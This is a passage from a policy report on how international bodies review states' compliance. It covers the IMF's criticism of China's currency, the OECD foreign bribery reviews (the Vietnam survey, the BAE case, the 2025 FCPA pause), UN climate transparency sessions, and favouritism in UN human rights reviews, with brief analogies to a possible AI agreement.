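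China accepted part of the IMF's assessment but denied that it was to blame. Its director on the IMF's Board, Zhang Zhengxin, attributed the export growth mainly to competitiveness and innovation, along with the effects of American trade policy, according to Newswav's *IMF urges China to pivot towards consumer-led expansion*. In October 2026 the central bank denied that it intended to weaken the yuan for a trade advantage. The Korea Times' *China has no need or intention to weaken yuan for trade edge* (2026) quotes the bank's complaint that foreign critics were "evading and shirking" their own responsibility to adjust.

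The central bank also used the IMF's analysis in its own defence. Sabah's *IMF'den Çin Yuanı uyarısı* (2026) reports the bank's argument that an estimate of the real exchange rate was not a call for the currency to rise against particular currencies, and that the IMF mainly wanted stronger demand at home. This reading was selective but had some basis, since Georgieva had put household spending first and expected the exchange rate to follow.

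China's response was more modest. In *People's Republic of China* (2026), IMF staff welcomed the country's measures to support demand but called them "modest relative to the scale of the challenges". The government announced another small stimulus package in September 2026, and the head of the IMF's Asia department again said it was not enough. By early October, the yuan had risen about 4 per cent against the dollar that year. Yet Setser (2026) wrote in *The World Should Not Ignore China's Undervalued Currency* that state banks were buying about $50 billion of foreign currency a month to hold the yuan down.

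Even the steps that matched the advice may have had other causes. *A stronger renminbi is not quick fix for global imbalances* (The Korea Times, 2026), a commentary from Beijing, traces the surplus to China's property slump and recommends better social insurance and higher household incomes. China's leaders had domestic reasons to take such steps.

One smaller concession looks more like a response to outside pressure. The IMF's directors called for better and more transparent data in February, and in October the central bank promised to give the Fund additional foreign exchange data from 2027. China gives up less by sharing data than by letting its currency strengthen, but the data could make future intervention easier to detect.

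### Investors and a quieter kind of criticism

The IMF seldom tries to shame its largest members. Mühleisen notes that the main findings on the United States and China were missing from Georgieva's speech before the spring meetings of 2026, from the IMF's global economic forecast and from the communiqué of its ministerial committee. For its advice to have an effect, the IMF depends mostly on persuading officials, or on reaching investors who can raise a government's borrowing costs.

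Britain's experience in 2022 shows why the IMF's effect on investors is hard to isolate. The government announced large tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, and the IMF publicly criticised the plan a few days later. The government abandoned most of it within weeks. But British bond prices had fallen sharply before the IMF spoke, so its criticism did not start the sell-off.

China is less exposed to this kind of pressure because a country with a large surplus lends more abroad than it borrows. The IMF's advice has had a similar bias. A 2025 evaluation by its Independent Evaluation Office found that external imbalances influenced the staff's budget recommendations more for deficit countries than for surplus countries.

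## The OECD reviews of foreign bribery laws

The OECD reviews how countries apply its 1997 Anti-Bribery Convention, which obliges governments to punish people and companies that bribe foreign officials. Before the convention, many European governments tolerated such bribes, and some made them tax-deductible. A government cannot veto the text of its bribery review, although the OECD does need a government's agreement to the text before publishing an economic survey of its country.

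The United States outlawed foreign bribery in 1977 through its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals who could still pay bribes. A country that ignores bribery by its own companies takes business from the others, which gives governments a reason to watch one another that they rarely have in human rights. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention also makes governments answer for what private companies do, as an AI agreement probably would.

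### How a review works

The Working Group on Bribery, which includes every party to the Convention, carries out the reviews. The OECD notes on its website that Transparency International, a campaign group, has called them the "gold standard" of monitoring. In Phase 1, the group checked whether each country's law met the Convention's requirements, and in Phase 2, whether the authorities were applying that law properly. In Phase 3, which began in 2010, it examined whether governments were investigating and punishing bribery. Phase 4 began in 2016 and focuses on enforcement, weaknesses left over from earlier reviews and each country's particular problems.

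The OECD (2023) describes the Phase 4 procedure in a monitoring guide. Two countries act as lead examiners, and where possible one has a legal system similar to that of the country under review. Each normally sends two experts, who work with the OECD's staff. For example, the team for an OECD follow-up report on the United States included a lawyer from Britain's Serious Fraud Office and another from Argentina's anti-corruption office. Such experts are harder to mislead about a neglected case than diplomats would be.

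The government answers a questionnaire and then hosts the examiners for two to four days. They question officials, prosecutors, judges and members of parliament, and hold separate sessions with companies and campaigners. Government officials may sit in on those sessions but should not intervene. Their presence could make witnesses cautious, but the examiners can compare what companies and campaigners tell them with what the government does. Campaigners can prepare because the OECD working group publishes a schedule of coming reviews, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Paper on good practices of anti-corruption monitoring mechanisms* (2026).

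The examiners and staff draft a report, the government comments on it, and the full group debates it in three readings. The group adopts the report by "consensus minus one", which means the state under review can have its objections included but cannot block the text. The OECD then publishes the report, and the government has two months to publish the summary and recommendations in its own language.

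The reports can be blunt. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes the Phase 3 report on Australia, where police had received 28 referrals of suspected foreign bribery but only one case had led to prosecutions. The evaluators called this "of serious concern".

Within two years the government must explain in writing what it has done about each recommendation, and give its reasons where it has done nothing. The group then decides whether the government has carried out each one fully, partly or not at all.

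### When a government does too little

If a country applies the Convention inadequately, the group can demand extra reports or repeat the review, including the visit, with a focus on the worst failings. If that fails, it can choose further measures from a list, in any order. It can write to the responsible minister, or send a high-level mission in which its chair and the heads of several delegations meet ministers in person. It can also issue a public statement, list neglected recommendations online, or publicly suspend the country's progress to the next phase.

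The group's closest measure to a sanction is a due diligence warning. After cautioning a government in private, the group can announce that companies from that country may deserve closer checks by those who do business with them. The government's failure would then become a problem for the country's exporters, who might lobby for reform. The FATF's lists are supposed to work in much the same way. But nobody has to act on the warning. Drago Kos, then the group's chair, said in 2015 that "we cannot literally force them to do anything" and that a country with little interest in its image might not do much.

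Many countries have done little to enforce their foreign bribery laws. In 2013 the OECD's Secretary-General acknowledged that over half of the Convention's parties had little or no enforcement. In the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery 2021 Annual Report* (2022), only 13 of the 44 parties reported ongoing criminal proceedings, against a total of 167 individuals and 14 companies or other organisations. Transparency International's 2022 assessment rated only the United States and Switzerland as active enforcers. Some countries have few cases to bring because they have few multinational companies, but that can't explain low enforcement by large exporters such as Japan.

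### Bribery by foreign companies in Vietnam

Prosecutions can rise without any fall in bribery, so Jensen and Malesky tried to measure bribery itself. They used seven annual surveys of foreign companies in Vietnam, published between 2010 and 2016. About 59 per cent of foreign investors there came from countries that had joined the Convention, mainly Japan and South Korea. Most of the others came from Taiwan, China and Singapore.

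Asking companies directly about bribes would have produced misleading answers. After Phase 3 began, the share of companies from member countries that declined to answer a direct question about bribery rose from about 26 to 33 per cent. The researchers therefore hid the question in a list. Half of the companies, chosen at random, saw three harmless ways of speeding up their business registration, such as hiring a local law firm. The other half saw the same three and a fourth, paying an "informal charge". Companies in both groups said only how many of these they had used, not which ones.

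Companies with the shorter list reported 1.629 activities on average, and those with the longer list 1.882. Since chance decided who got which list, the bribe should account for the difference:

1.882 − 1.629 = 0.253.

About 25 per cent of the companies had therefore paid a bribe to register.

The researchers then compared companies that registered before 2010 with those that registered later, when governments and companies knew that Phase 3 was coming. Bribery fell from about 30 to 22 per cent among companies from member countries, and rose from 21 to nearly 27 per cent among companies from other countries. After adjustments for industry, survey year and company characteristics, bribery by the member countries' companies fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to the others. Of that difference, 14.4 points came from a rise among the others, and only about 5 points from a fall among the member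 countries' companies.

The results also depended on whether the home government had investigated or punished any foreign bribery in the previous year. The right-hand column below shows each relative change plus the 14.4-point rise among outsiders.

| Company's home country | Change relative to companies from outside the Convention | Implied change in bribery |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Convention | – | +14.4 points |
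| In the Convention, no enforcement | −13.9 points | +0.5 points |
| In the Convention, some enforcement | −22.5 points | −8.1 points |

Jensen and Malesky conclude that reputation kept bribery from rising where governments did not enforce the law, and that only enforcement made it fall. They think a company might fear losing partners or licences in other member countries because of a published report. Their best evidence comes from four similar Asian economies. Japan and South Korea prosecuted almost nobody, yet bribery by their companies fell by 21 points relative to bribery by companies from Taiwan and Singapore. Across all the countries without enforcement, the estimated difference was 13.9 points, which was too uncertain to rule out chance.

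The comparison assumes that without Phase 3, companies from member countries would have bribed more after 2010, as companies from other countries did. But Phase 3 may itself have led those other companies to bribe more, because when some competitors stop paying bribes, those who still pay have more to gain. The Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery* summarises later research in which the extra bribery by outsiders was large enough to cancel out the reduction among members. Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, test the same theory. If the theory is right, 19.3 points overstates the benefit, because it counts bribery that the Convention caused among outsiders as bribery it prevented among members.

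Companies may also have started paying through intermediaries. The list included hiring a local firm as a harmless activity, so the survey could not detect a bribe hidden in a consultant's bill. For government contracts, where bribes may matter more than in registration, the researchers found no robust evidence that bribery fell.

### Review or American prosecution?

Officials who take part in the reviews feel pressure. *How can we make sure states do not only sign international anticorruption agreements ...* discusses Jongen's 2015 survey of the Working Group's delegates and staff and the 17 interviews she held between 2014 and 2020. The 74 people who answered the survey, about 39 per cent of those she asked, generally thought that the reviews exposed what governments were doing, put pressure on them and helped officials learn. But participants doubted that the reviews could overcome a lack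 of political will.

Who attends the meetings may be part of the explanation. About half of the delegates worked for justice ministries, prosecution services or attorneys general. Such an official may already agree when told that her country prosecutes too few cases, and may have asked her government for more investigators without getting them.

The FCPA lets American prosecutors charge foreign companies that have certain links to the United States, such as shares traded there, even when the company's home country lacks the political will to act. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, followed countries over time and found that those whose companies had faced American action were about twenty times as likely to enforce their own foreign bribery laws. A government might prefer prosecuting its own companies to having them pay fines to the United States.

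The true effect may well be smaller, because a single scandal can prompt investigations in two countries at once. German and American authorities both investigated Siemens, for instance, and announced their settlements on the same day in December 2008. Still, American enforcement seems to influence the behaviour of companies it has not targeted. In a draft paper covering up to 9,262 companies in 20 countries, Cheng and Jandhyala found such an influence, including on some companies outside American jurisdiction.

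This complicates the evidence from Vietnam, since heavy American fines on foreign companies became common at about the time Phase 3 began. Japanese and South Korean companies may have feared American prosecutors more than a critical report. But Taiwanese and Singaporean companies also do business in the United States, so fear of prosecution would explain the difference between the two groups only if the Taiwanese and Singaporean companies felt less exposed to it.

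The treaty and the prosecutions also depended on each other. Brewster argues in an article on the FCPA that the Convention was critical to expanding the act's enforcement. As long as only American companies faced prosecution, they lost business to their rivals when enforcement was strict. The Convention established that foreign bribery was also wrong under international law, which gave American prosecutors a legitimate basis for pursuing foreign companies as well as American ones. When she wrote, seven of the ten largest FCPA penalties had fallen on foreign companies.

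If Brewster is right, the Convention changed behaviour a great deal, but largely by making fines possible. The evidence that published criticism changed behaviour without the threat of prosecution is much weaker and comes mainly from the comparison of four Asian economies.

### BAE Systems and the Al-Yamamah inquiry

From 1985 Britain sold Saudi Arabia military aircraft and other equipment in a series of deals called Al-Yamamah. The main contractor was the company that became BAE Systems. In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office began investigating allegations that BAE had bribed Saudi officials, which the company denied. In 2006, as investigators sought details of Swiss bank accounts, Saudi representatives threatened to stop sharing counter-terrorism intelligence and to abandon a planned purchase of fighter jets. The office's director, Robert Wardle, ended the inquiry on 14 December that year, citing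 national and international security.

Article 5 of the Convention forbids governments to let economic interests or relations with another state influence a bribery investigation, but it does not mention national security. The British government could therefore argue that it had complied with the Convention, although the danger to national security it described came from a quarrel with another state.

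Within weeks, in January 2007, the Working Group expressed serious concerns about whether the decision was consistent with the Convention. In March it ordered a repeat review, with a visit to Britain the following year. Campaigners challenged the decision in the British courts and won in April 2008, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against them in July. Wardle said in evidence that he would have stopped the inquiry even if he had believed that doing so broke the Convention, so by his own account no finding by the Working Group could have changed his mind.

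In its October 2008 report, the group was harshest about Britain's bribery law, which it had criticised for years. The law was old and made it very difficult to convict a company. The group warned that foreign partners and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully. In April 2010 Parliament passed the Bribery Act, under which a company commits an offence if it fails to prevent bribery on its behalf and cannot show that it had adequate safeguards. Lordi (2012) thought the Act reached so far beyond Britain's borders that it could itself cause legal problems.

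Jensen and Malesky consider Britain's commitments under the Convention a strong motive for the Act. The reform also had domestic origins, because the Law Commission, which advises the government on legislation, had recommended a new law in 1998. The review probably helped end a long delay. In the survey in Vietnam, bribery by British companies fell from 45 per cent before 2010 to 24 per cent afterwards, although British companies made up a small part of the sample.

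The inquiry stayed closed. In March 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a fine of $400 million, in a case that covered its Saudi business and other matters. The charges were for false statements to the American government, including about BAE's anti-bribery measures, and not for bribery. So the Working Group's pressure had more influence on the law for future cases than on the inquiry, which ministers believed could lead an ally to stop sharing intelligence with Britain.

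### The American pause of 2025

On 10 February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new FCPA investigations and review existing ones. He claimed in the order that earlier enforcement had been "stretched beyond proper bounds", according to JURIST's *Trump administration pauses prosecutions of individuals and entities bribing foreign officials* (2025). During the pause, Attorney General Pam Bondi had to specifically approve any new case and could extend the review, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*.

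The administration argued that the FCPA harmed both national security and the competitiveness of American companies. Competitiveness is the kind of economic interest that Article 5 excludes, so the conflict with the Convention was more open than in the British case. Britain had dropped one investigation while saying it still supported the rules, whereas the United States suspended most new enforcement and named commercial advantage as a reason.

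Campaigners and former officials objected publicly. On 19 February Transparency International (2025) wrote to the Working Group ahead of its meeting of 5–8 March, expressing "deep concern" about the order. Nicola Bonucci, who had overseen the Convention's drafting, wrote to Bondi with two former chairs of the Working Group, Kos and Mark Pieth, and others. They argued that weaker enforcement would expose American companies to more demands for bribes, according to the International Bar Association's *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. In March prosecutors from Britain, France and Switzerland formed a joint anti-corruption taskforce, which could take on some of the cases the Americans left.

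The Working Group's own response is harder to judge because it debates its evaluations in confidence, so delegates could criticise the United States sharply without the public hearing of it. Its rules allow it to demand a report from any member at any time and to make its concerns public.

The Justice Department lifted the pause in June 2025 and issued new guidelines. Two months later it had begun no new cases that year, according to the National Law Review (2025), though trials of individuals from earlier cases were still scheduled for 2026. The article also criticised the department for prioritising cases against foreign companies over cases against American ones. That would undo the even-handedness that, in Brewster's account, made American prosecution of foreign companies legitimate.

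Before the pause, Lady (2022) predicted in a dissertation that the American campaign against foreign bribery would fail because states' national interests were too strong. The pause supports part of that prediction, since the country that had campaigned hardest for the Convention decided that enforcing it was too burdensome. The Working Group could in theory issue a due diligence warning about American companies, but few banks or suppliers could afford to avoid doing business with them.

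## Review sessions in the UN climate regime

The climate regime's review sessions are much gentler than the OECD's bribery reviews. Governments question one another for a few minutes at a UN conference, and the session ends without recommendations or a verdict.

### From two procedures to one

Developed and developing countries used to go through separate reviews. From 2014, developed countries underwent multilateral assessment, in which any government could send them written questions about their emissions and targets and then question their delegates in person. From 2016, developing countries had a lighter procedure called the facilitative sharing of views, a workshop where they presented their reports and answered questions.

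The difference came from a dispute over sovereignty. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, the United States wanted outsiders to check developing countries' promised emission cuts, and China objected that this was intrusive. Negotiators settled on international "consultations and analysis" that would respect national sovereignty.

The Paris Agreement put both groups of countries into one review process and applied the gentler terms to all of them. Article 13 requires the process to be facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive. Without that wording, many governments might have refused any review of their pledges.

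Each government now submits a biennial transparency report on its emissions and its progress towards its pledge. Experts review the report, and the government then answers other governments' questions in a session called the "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". This session replaces both older formats, although the UN climate secretariat's report on the June 2026 meetings still listed one of them, the facilitative sharing of views (UNFCCC, 2026).

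### What reviewers may not judge

The detailed rules, which governments adopted in Katowice in 2018, forbid the expert reviewers from making political judgments or assessing whether a pledge is adequate. According to Icmeli's secretariat presentation, *Transparency Outlook*, the experts check whether the reported information is consistent, consider progress towards the pledge and identify possible improvements.

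Suppose a government promises to cut emissions by 5 per cent when it could easily manage 30. The experts can report whether it is on course to meet its target, but not that the target is far too low. Under the same rule, reviewers of AI pledges could check whether a company ran a safety test it had promised, but not whether the test was worth running.

Governments can ask about progress towards a pledge and about climate finance, the money that rich countries provide to help poorer ones. Only governments that belong to the Paris Agreement may ask questions (Gardiner, 2026, *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement from the Chair*). Campaigners can attend, and anyone can watch online. A government may reply that a written question falls outside the permitted scope.

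### The first reports and sessions

The first transparency reports were due on 31 December 2024. Öko-Institut's *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement* (2025) found that 86 governments met the deadline. By April 2025, 101 countries had submitted reports, and together they produced about 75 per cent of the world's 2020 emissions, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025).

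By November 2026 there were 140 reports, so more than 50 were still missing almost two years after the deadline. This count comes from the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft that governments at the Antalya climate summit failed to adopt. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) attributes that failure to a dispute over fossil fuels, which was unrelated to reporting.

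The least developed countries and small island states may report at their own discretion, so a missing report is not always a breach. *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC* (Pingault and Martius, 2025) found that no country on the climate convention's list of industrialised states was missing a report in February 2025.

Three governments took part in the first question session, in June 2025. Nine more took part in November 2025 and 37 more in June 2026, including China, the largest emitter. The Antalya draft gave a total of 80, which implies that about 31 more took part there in November 2026. The United States has withdrawn from the agreement, so it no longer has to attend.

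The figures below for the November 2025 session come from UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026), and those for the June session come from its later report of the same name (2026). The averages were calculated by simple division.

| | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties under review | 9 | 37 |
| Written questions | 111 | 182 |
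| Written questions per party reviewed | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| Parties that sent written questions | 7 | 7 |
| Spoken questions | 54 | 148 |
| Spoken questions per party reviewed | 6 | 4 |
| Parties that asked spoken questions | 21 | 24 |

As the sessions grew, each government received less scrutiny. The organisers' plan for Antalya, which repeated the June format, gave each group of four or five governments about 90 minutes. If each government used its full five minutes for an opening statement, that left 13 to 18 minutes per government for questions. In June, 42 of the 148 spoken questions went unanswered in the room because time ran out, and the organisers asked for written replies.

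Only wealthy parties sent written questions in June: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Belize, Malawi and Samoa were among those that spoke in the session. China asked no questions in November or June. About half of the spoken questions in June concerned governments' pledges and their policies for cutting emissions, and about a fifth their reporting arrangements, according to UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026).

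Most of the delegates who spoke for the 37 governments in June worked for environment, climate or energy ministries, and none worked for a finance ministry. Like the prosecutors in the bribery group, they may already agree with their critics but lack the power to act.

Supporters want governments to make more use of the sessions. C2ES (2026), an American climate think tank, calls them a form of peer review and "an underutilized process". But C2ES's *Harnessing the FMCP* (2025) lists public praise for countries' progress among their purposes. Praise could encourage a government that is doing well, but a government loses nothing by going without it.

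The sessions are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on emissions, and many pledges run until 2030 or later. The best evidence on whether this kind of review could work comes from experiments.

### A laboratory game of pledge and review

In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) tested whether review makes people contribute more or only promise more. They had 195 students in Germany play a game in groups of five.

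Each student received five black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. A player who contributed a chip gave up its value but earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a "catastrophe" cost each player €20. Above 50, the risk fell with every chip:

probability of catastrophe = (100 − *Q*) / 50,

where *Q* is the number of chips contributed. Each extra chip above 50 therefore reduced the risk by 2 percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each player. With the €0.05 return, a red chip was worth €0.45 to the player who contributed it and €2.25 to the whole group, but it cost that player €1. The group did best if everyone contributed everything, yet each player was tempted to leave the red chips to the others.

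Players first proposed targets for the group, and the middle proposal was adopted. They then pledged individual amounts and contributed over two rounds. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three versions of the game, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient). They gave the grades after pledging in one version, between the two rounds in another, and after both rounds in the third. Everyone saw the average grades, which did not affect anyone's earnings.

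Players who expected a review right after pledging or at the end of the game proposed targets about 13 chips higher than players without a review. Pledges were also higher in all three versions with a review, though the evidence for this was weaker. Contributions did not rise significantly in any version, and the largest increase was 19 per cent, when the review came at the end. The average risk of catastrophe was 62 per cent in that version and 84 per cent without a review, but each version had only about ten groups, and chance could explain the difference.

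If that increase was real, the prospect of a bad grade must have caused it, because players finished contributing before they saw their grades. That would fit Kaire's argument that criticism works mainly as a threat.

The timing of the review also changed what earned a good grade. In reviews held right after the pledges, players who promised more got better grades, since there was nothing else to judge. In reviews at the end, among players who had contributed equally, those who had promised more got worse grades. A review held soon after governments announce their pledges could reward them for ambitious pledges that they don't intend to keep.

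A few free riders could lower a whole group's contributions, because other players gave less when they saw someone holding back. Barrett and Dannenberg defined free riders as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that gave 50 chips or fewer in total had 1.66 free riders on average, compared with 0.09 in the 11 groups that gave at least 75.

The game left out much of what might make review effective. The players were anonymous, had no voters to answer to and did not need one another's trust afterwards, so it tested only whether they minded their peers' disapproval. But the game also made review easier than it is in real life, because everyone could see exactly what the others had contributed. Real climate pledges are hard to compare because some limit total emissions and others limit emissions per unit of economic output. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign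 that review did harm, and they recommended combining it with other measures.

### Would voters mind a broken climate pledge?

Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, studied voters, whom that game left out. Their main experiment, in 2018, asked 2,884 Americans to imagine that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and promised to cut emissions by 25 per cent. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the government then did nothing, passed laws to cut emissions by 5 per cent, or made the full cut. A random half of all participants also read that many countries had said the United States "should be ashamed of itself".

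| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5% | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25%, as promised | 73% | 70% |

Criticism had a large effect only when the government had partly kept its promise. Few people approved of a government that did nothing, whether or not foreigners criticised it, and those who read that the government had kept its word mostly dismissed the criticism. Without criticism, a government would gain 9 points of approval by moving from the small cut to the full one. It would gain about 30 if foreigners criticised it only when it fell short.

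Criticism also reduced the small cut's popularity advantage over doing nothing from 47 points to 26. A government that could not manage the full cut would then have less reason to attempt a partial one.

An apology could undo most of the damage. In a second experiment, when the government admitted that the critics were right and promised to do more, criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 8 points instead of 22. A defiant reply accusing other countries of meddling reduced the loss only to 16 points. Tingley and Tomz did not test how long people would accept an apology if emissions stayed the same.

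Criticism of the 5 per cent cut lowered approval by 24 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. In another experiment in January 2021, whether the critics were American allies made no significant difference.

These results show how people might react if they heard the criticism, but many would not hear it. Nobody at the UN sessions tells a government that it should be ashamed, either. Campaigners, journalists or foreign leaders would have to turn a polite exchange about emissions data into the kind of criticism used in the experiment.

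### Where climate experts expect shaming to work

Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor asked more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for UN climate conferences what they thought of naming and shaming. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* reports that 77 per cent supported using the Paris transparency system to compare countries' efforts. Fifty-seven per cent expected naming and shaming to substantially affect climate policy in their own country.

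Those who expected the most from naming and shaming tended to come from democracies with strong institutions, public concern about the climate and ambitious, credible pledges. The researchers thought it least likely to work in countries without strong democratic institutions, including some large emitters such as China. Shaming would then have the most influence on governments already likely to keep their pledges. Carlton replied that even committed governments can backslide when circumstances change, and that European governments could easily have returned to coal after Russia invaded Ukraine.

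European governments also had binding climate targets under EU law, so their example does not isolate the effect of shaming. Perception surveys like this one record expectations, not results. The participants' judgment of which countries would respond to shaming is more useful, because many participants know their own government well.

Respondents wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to do the shaming. Carlton said that such organisations try to win countries' cooperation rather than condemn them, and that campaigners and the media are more effective at shaming. Campaigners and journalists can watch the Paris sessions but cannot ask questions.

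### Does transparency do anything else?

Gupta and van Asselt (2019), in *Transparency in multilateral climate politics*, questioned the assumption that more transparency makes governments more accountable. Governments disagree about who should answer to whom, and for what, and these disagreements extend to the reporting rules. Many developing countries want rich ones to account for the climate finance they promised, while rich countries want more information about emissions, and even a detailed report can leave such a dispute unresolved.

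Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts (2020) doubted that the Paris transparency rules would lead governments to strengthen their pledges. An obvious obstacle is that the rules bar reviewers from judging whether a pledge is adequate.

Defenders of the system reply that reporting helps governments build the capacity to make climate policy. To write a report, a ministry has to collect data on energy, farming and industry, train staff and persuade other departments to share what they know. Expert reviewers identify where a country needs help, and the Paris Agreement requires support for developing countries' reporting (UNFCCC 2026). PATPA's *Lessons Learned from first Biennial Transparency Reports* draws on a 2025 meeting of about 80 specialists and negotiators from 37 countries, who compared how they had prepared their reports.

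This benefit may be large in a country that has never regularly measured its emissions, but, as with reporting on torture, it does not depend on reputation. Governments' second reports are due by 31 December 2026 and should show whether the data have improved.

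## Criticism from friends, criticism from rivals, and defiance

In a peer review, governments choose whom to question and how hard to press them, and some, like China at the recent climate sessions, ask no questions. If governments spare their allies, a serious breach may attract little criticism. If most of the criticism comes from rivals, the government under review can dismiss it as hostility.

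### Who criticises whom

Critics of the old UN Commission on Human Rights said its members condemned enemies and protected friends. James Lebovic and Erik Voeten tested this in *The Politics of Shame* (2006), using the Commission's record from 1977 to 2001. They found, according to Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones*, that power politics and partisan ties mattered less after the Cold War, while a country's treaty commitments, military capabilities and part in joint work such as peacekeeping mattered more. The complaint therefore fits the Commission's earlier years better than its later ones, although the role of military capabilities suggests that members never looked at conduct alone.

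Condemnation by the Commission was also fairly rare. In Hafner-Burton's data for 1975 to 2000, it passed a resolution against a country in about 14 per cent of country-years.

Campaigners are selective too. In 2000, eleven countries had the worst possible score for political terror, a measure that covers killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Only three of them (China, Russia and Sierra Leone) were among the ten countries that Amnesty International criticised most that year, a list that also included Britain and the United States. James Ron, Howard Ramos and Kathleen Rodgers studied Amnesty's output on 148 countries and found that it wrote more about powerful states and about abuses in which Western governments were complicit, for example through military aid. Amnesty may have good reasons for this, since its Western members can lobby their own governments, but the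 amount of criticism a country receives is a poor guide to how badly its government behaves.

Governments sometimes admit that they put friendship ahead of human rights. In September 2015, Saudi Arabia was in line to chair a UN human rights panel while it was planning to behead a young dissident. Asked about the appointment, a US State Department official said, "We would welcome it. We're close allies." Leaked documents indicated that Britain had traded votes with Saudi Arabia so that both would win seats on the Human Rights Council.

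### How friendly governments review each other

Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten measured this favouritism in *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018). They used 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions of the Universal Periodic Review, which covered 192 countries' first reviews and 112 countries' second reviews. They scored each recommendation's severity by what it asked the government to do.

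| Severity | What the recommendation asks for | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very little, such as sharing best practices | 96% |
| 2 | General action, often with verbs such as "encourage" | 84% |
| 3 | A change in behaviour | 56% |

They then looked at four kinds of tie between the reviewer and the state under review: similar voting in the UN General Assembly, a formal military alliance, arms sales and aid. Governments decide whether to speak at all, so the researchers first modelled that choice. The reviewer made a recommendation in a quarter of the 58,224 pairs of a possible reviewer and a state under review. Governments that voted alike and military allies were more likely to take part in each other's reviews, but they asked for less when they did.

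To study the replies, Terman and Voeten compared recommendations of the same severity on the same broad topic. They also adjusted for each country's usual behaviour as a reviewer and as a target, and for the gap between the two countries' human rights records.

| Reviewer's tie to the state under review | Severity of its recommendations (scale of 1 to 3) | Chance that the state accepts them |
|---|---|---|
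| Votes more like it at the UN, by one standard deviation | 0.13 lower | 6 percentage points higher |
| Is its military ally | 0.04 lower | Higher, but only when the model leaves out UN voting |
| Sells it arms | No detectable difference | Higher |
| Buys arms from it | 0.09 lower | No higher acceptance expected |
| Gives it aid | Lower when the recipient takes a large share of the donor's aid | Higher in some versions of the model |

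Among the most severe recommendations, the advantage in acceptance for those from states with similar UN voting records rose from 6 to 8 percentage points. The content of a recommendation still mattered much more than its source. In the raw figures, acceptance was 28 points lower for requests to change behaviour than for general requests.

Tunisia's review in 2008 shows how mild friends can be. Of the 64 governments that spoke, more than 50 congratulated the country on its performance. Japan, an aid donor, called it a model of democracy. France, the former colonial power and also a donor, avoided the subjects of torture and freedom of expression. Less than three years later, Tunisians overthrew their president in a mass uprising.

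Despite favouritism towards partners, Terman and Voeten counted 1,454 recommendations of the highest severity from military allies and 339 from arms suppliers. Together with the higher acceptance rates, this suggests that governments sometimes criticise their partners seriously and that the partners pay attention.

Acceptance is a weak measure of influence, though. As the counts of implementation showed, governments often accept what they already plan to do. Friends may also pick requests they expect the other side to grant. On torture, one state might recommend a new complaints office and another the prosecution of a police chief. Both recommendations are requests for a change in behaviour and would get the same severity score, but the first is much easier to accept. If friends tend to make the easier requests, their higher acceptance rate is partly a selection effect.

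Later research makes this more likely. Terman and Byun (2021), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that governments tend to criticise rivals on sensitive issues that threaten a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer subjects with friends. In Terman and Voeten's data, governments were about 10 percentage points more likely to accept recommendations on women, children and trafficking than recommendations in the comparison group, while recommendations on migration met more resistance.

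Terman and Voeten's model adjusted for eight broad topics, so friends' choice of topics, such as women's rights rather than migration, cannot explain the difference in acceptance. The difference could still arise if friends make easier requests within each topic.

The choice of topics also affects what a review reveals. A government with many friends could receive many recommendations but hardly any questions about how it stays in power, while one with many enemies might be asked about little else, even if its conduct were no worse.

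### Those who count most say least

The governments best placed to influence a state by criticizing it also have the most to lose by doing so. An ally or arms supplier can withhold something the target wants, but speaking out could damage a relationship it values. A rival risks much less by speaking, but the target also has less to lose by ignoring it. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that rivals are quick to condemn but often provoke resistance, while friends are the most effective critics but can be reluctant to impose meaningful sanctions. She told UChicago News, in *Why shaming other countries often backfires*, that shaming is "most common in situations where it's the least likely to be effective". In an AI agreement, the United States and China would be natural critics of each other, and each could easily dismiss the other's criticism.

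Aid may discourage both weaker recipients and powerful donors from criticising each other. One African diplomat said he would think twice before criticising Western states that gave his country aid. When the Obama administration renewed $1.3 billion in military aid to Egypt after a crackdown on dissent, Secretary of State John Kerry raised human rights only indirectly at a joint press conference with his Egyptian counterpart. He may have been franker in private, but the public record of a review would not show any such pressure.

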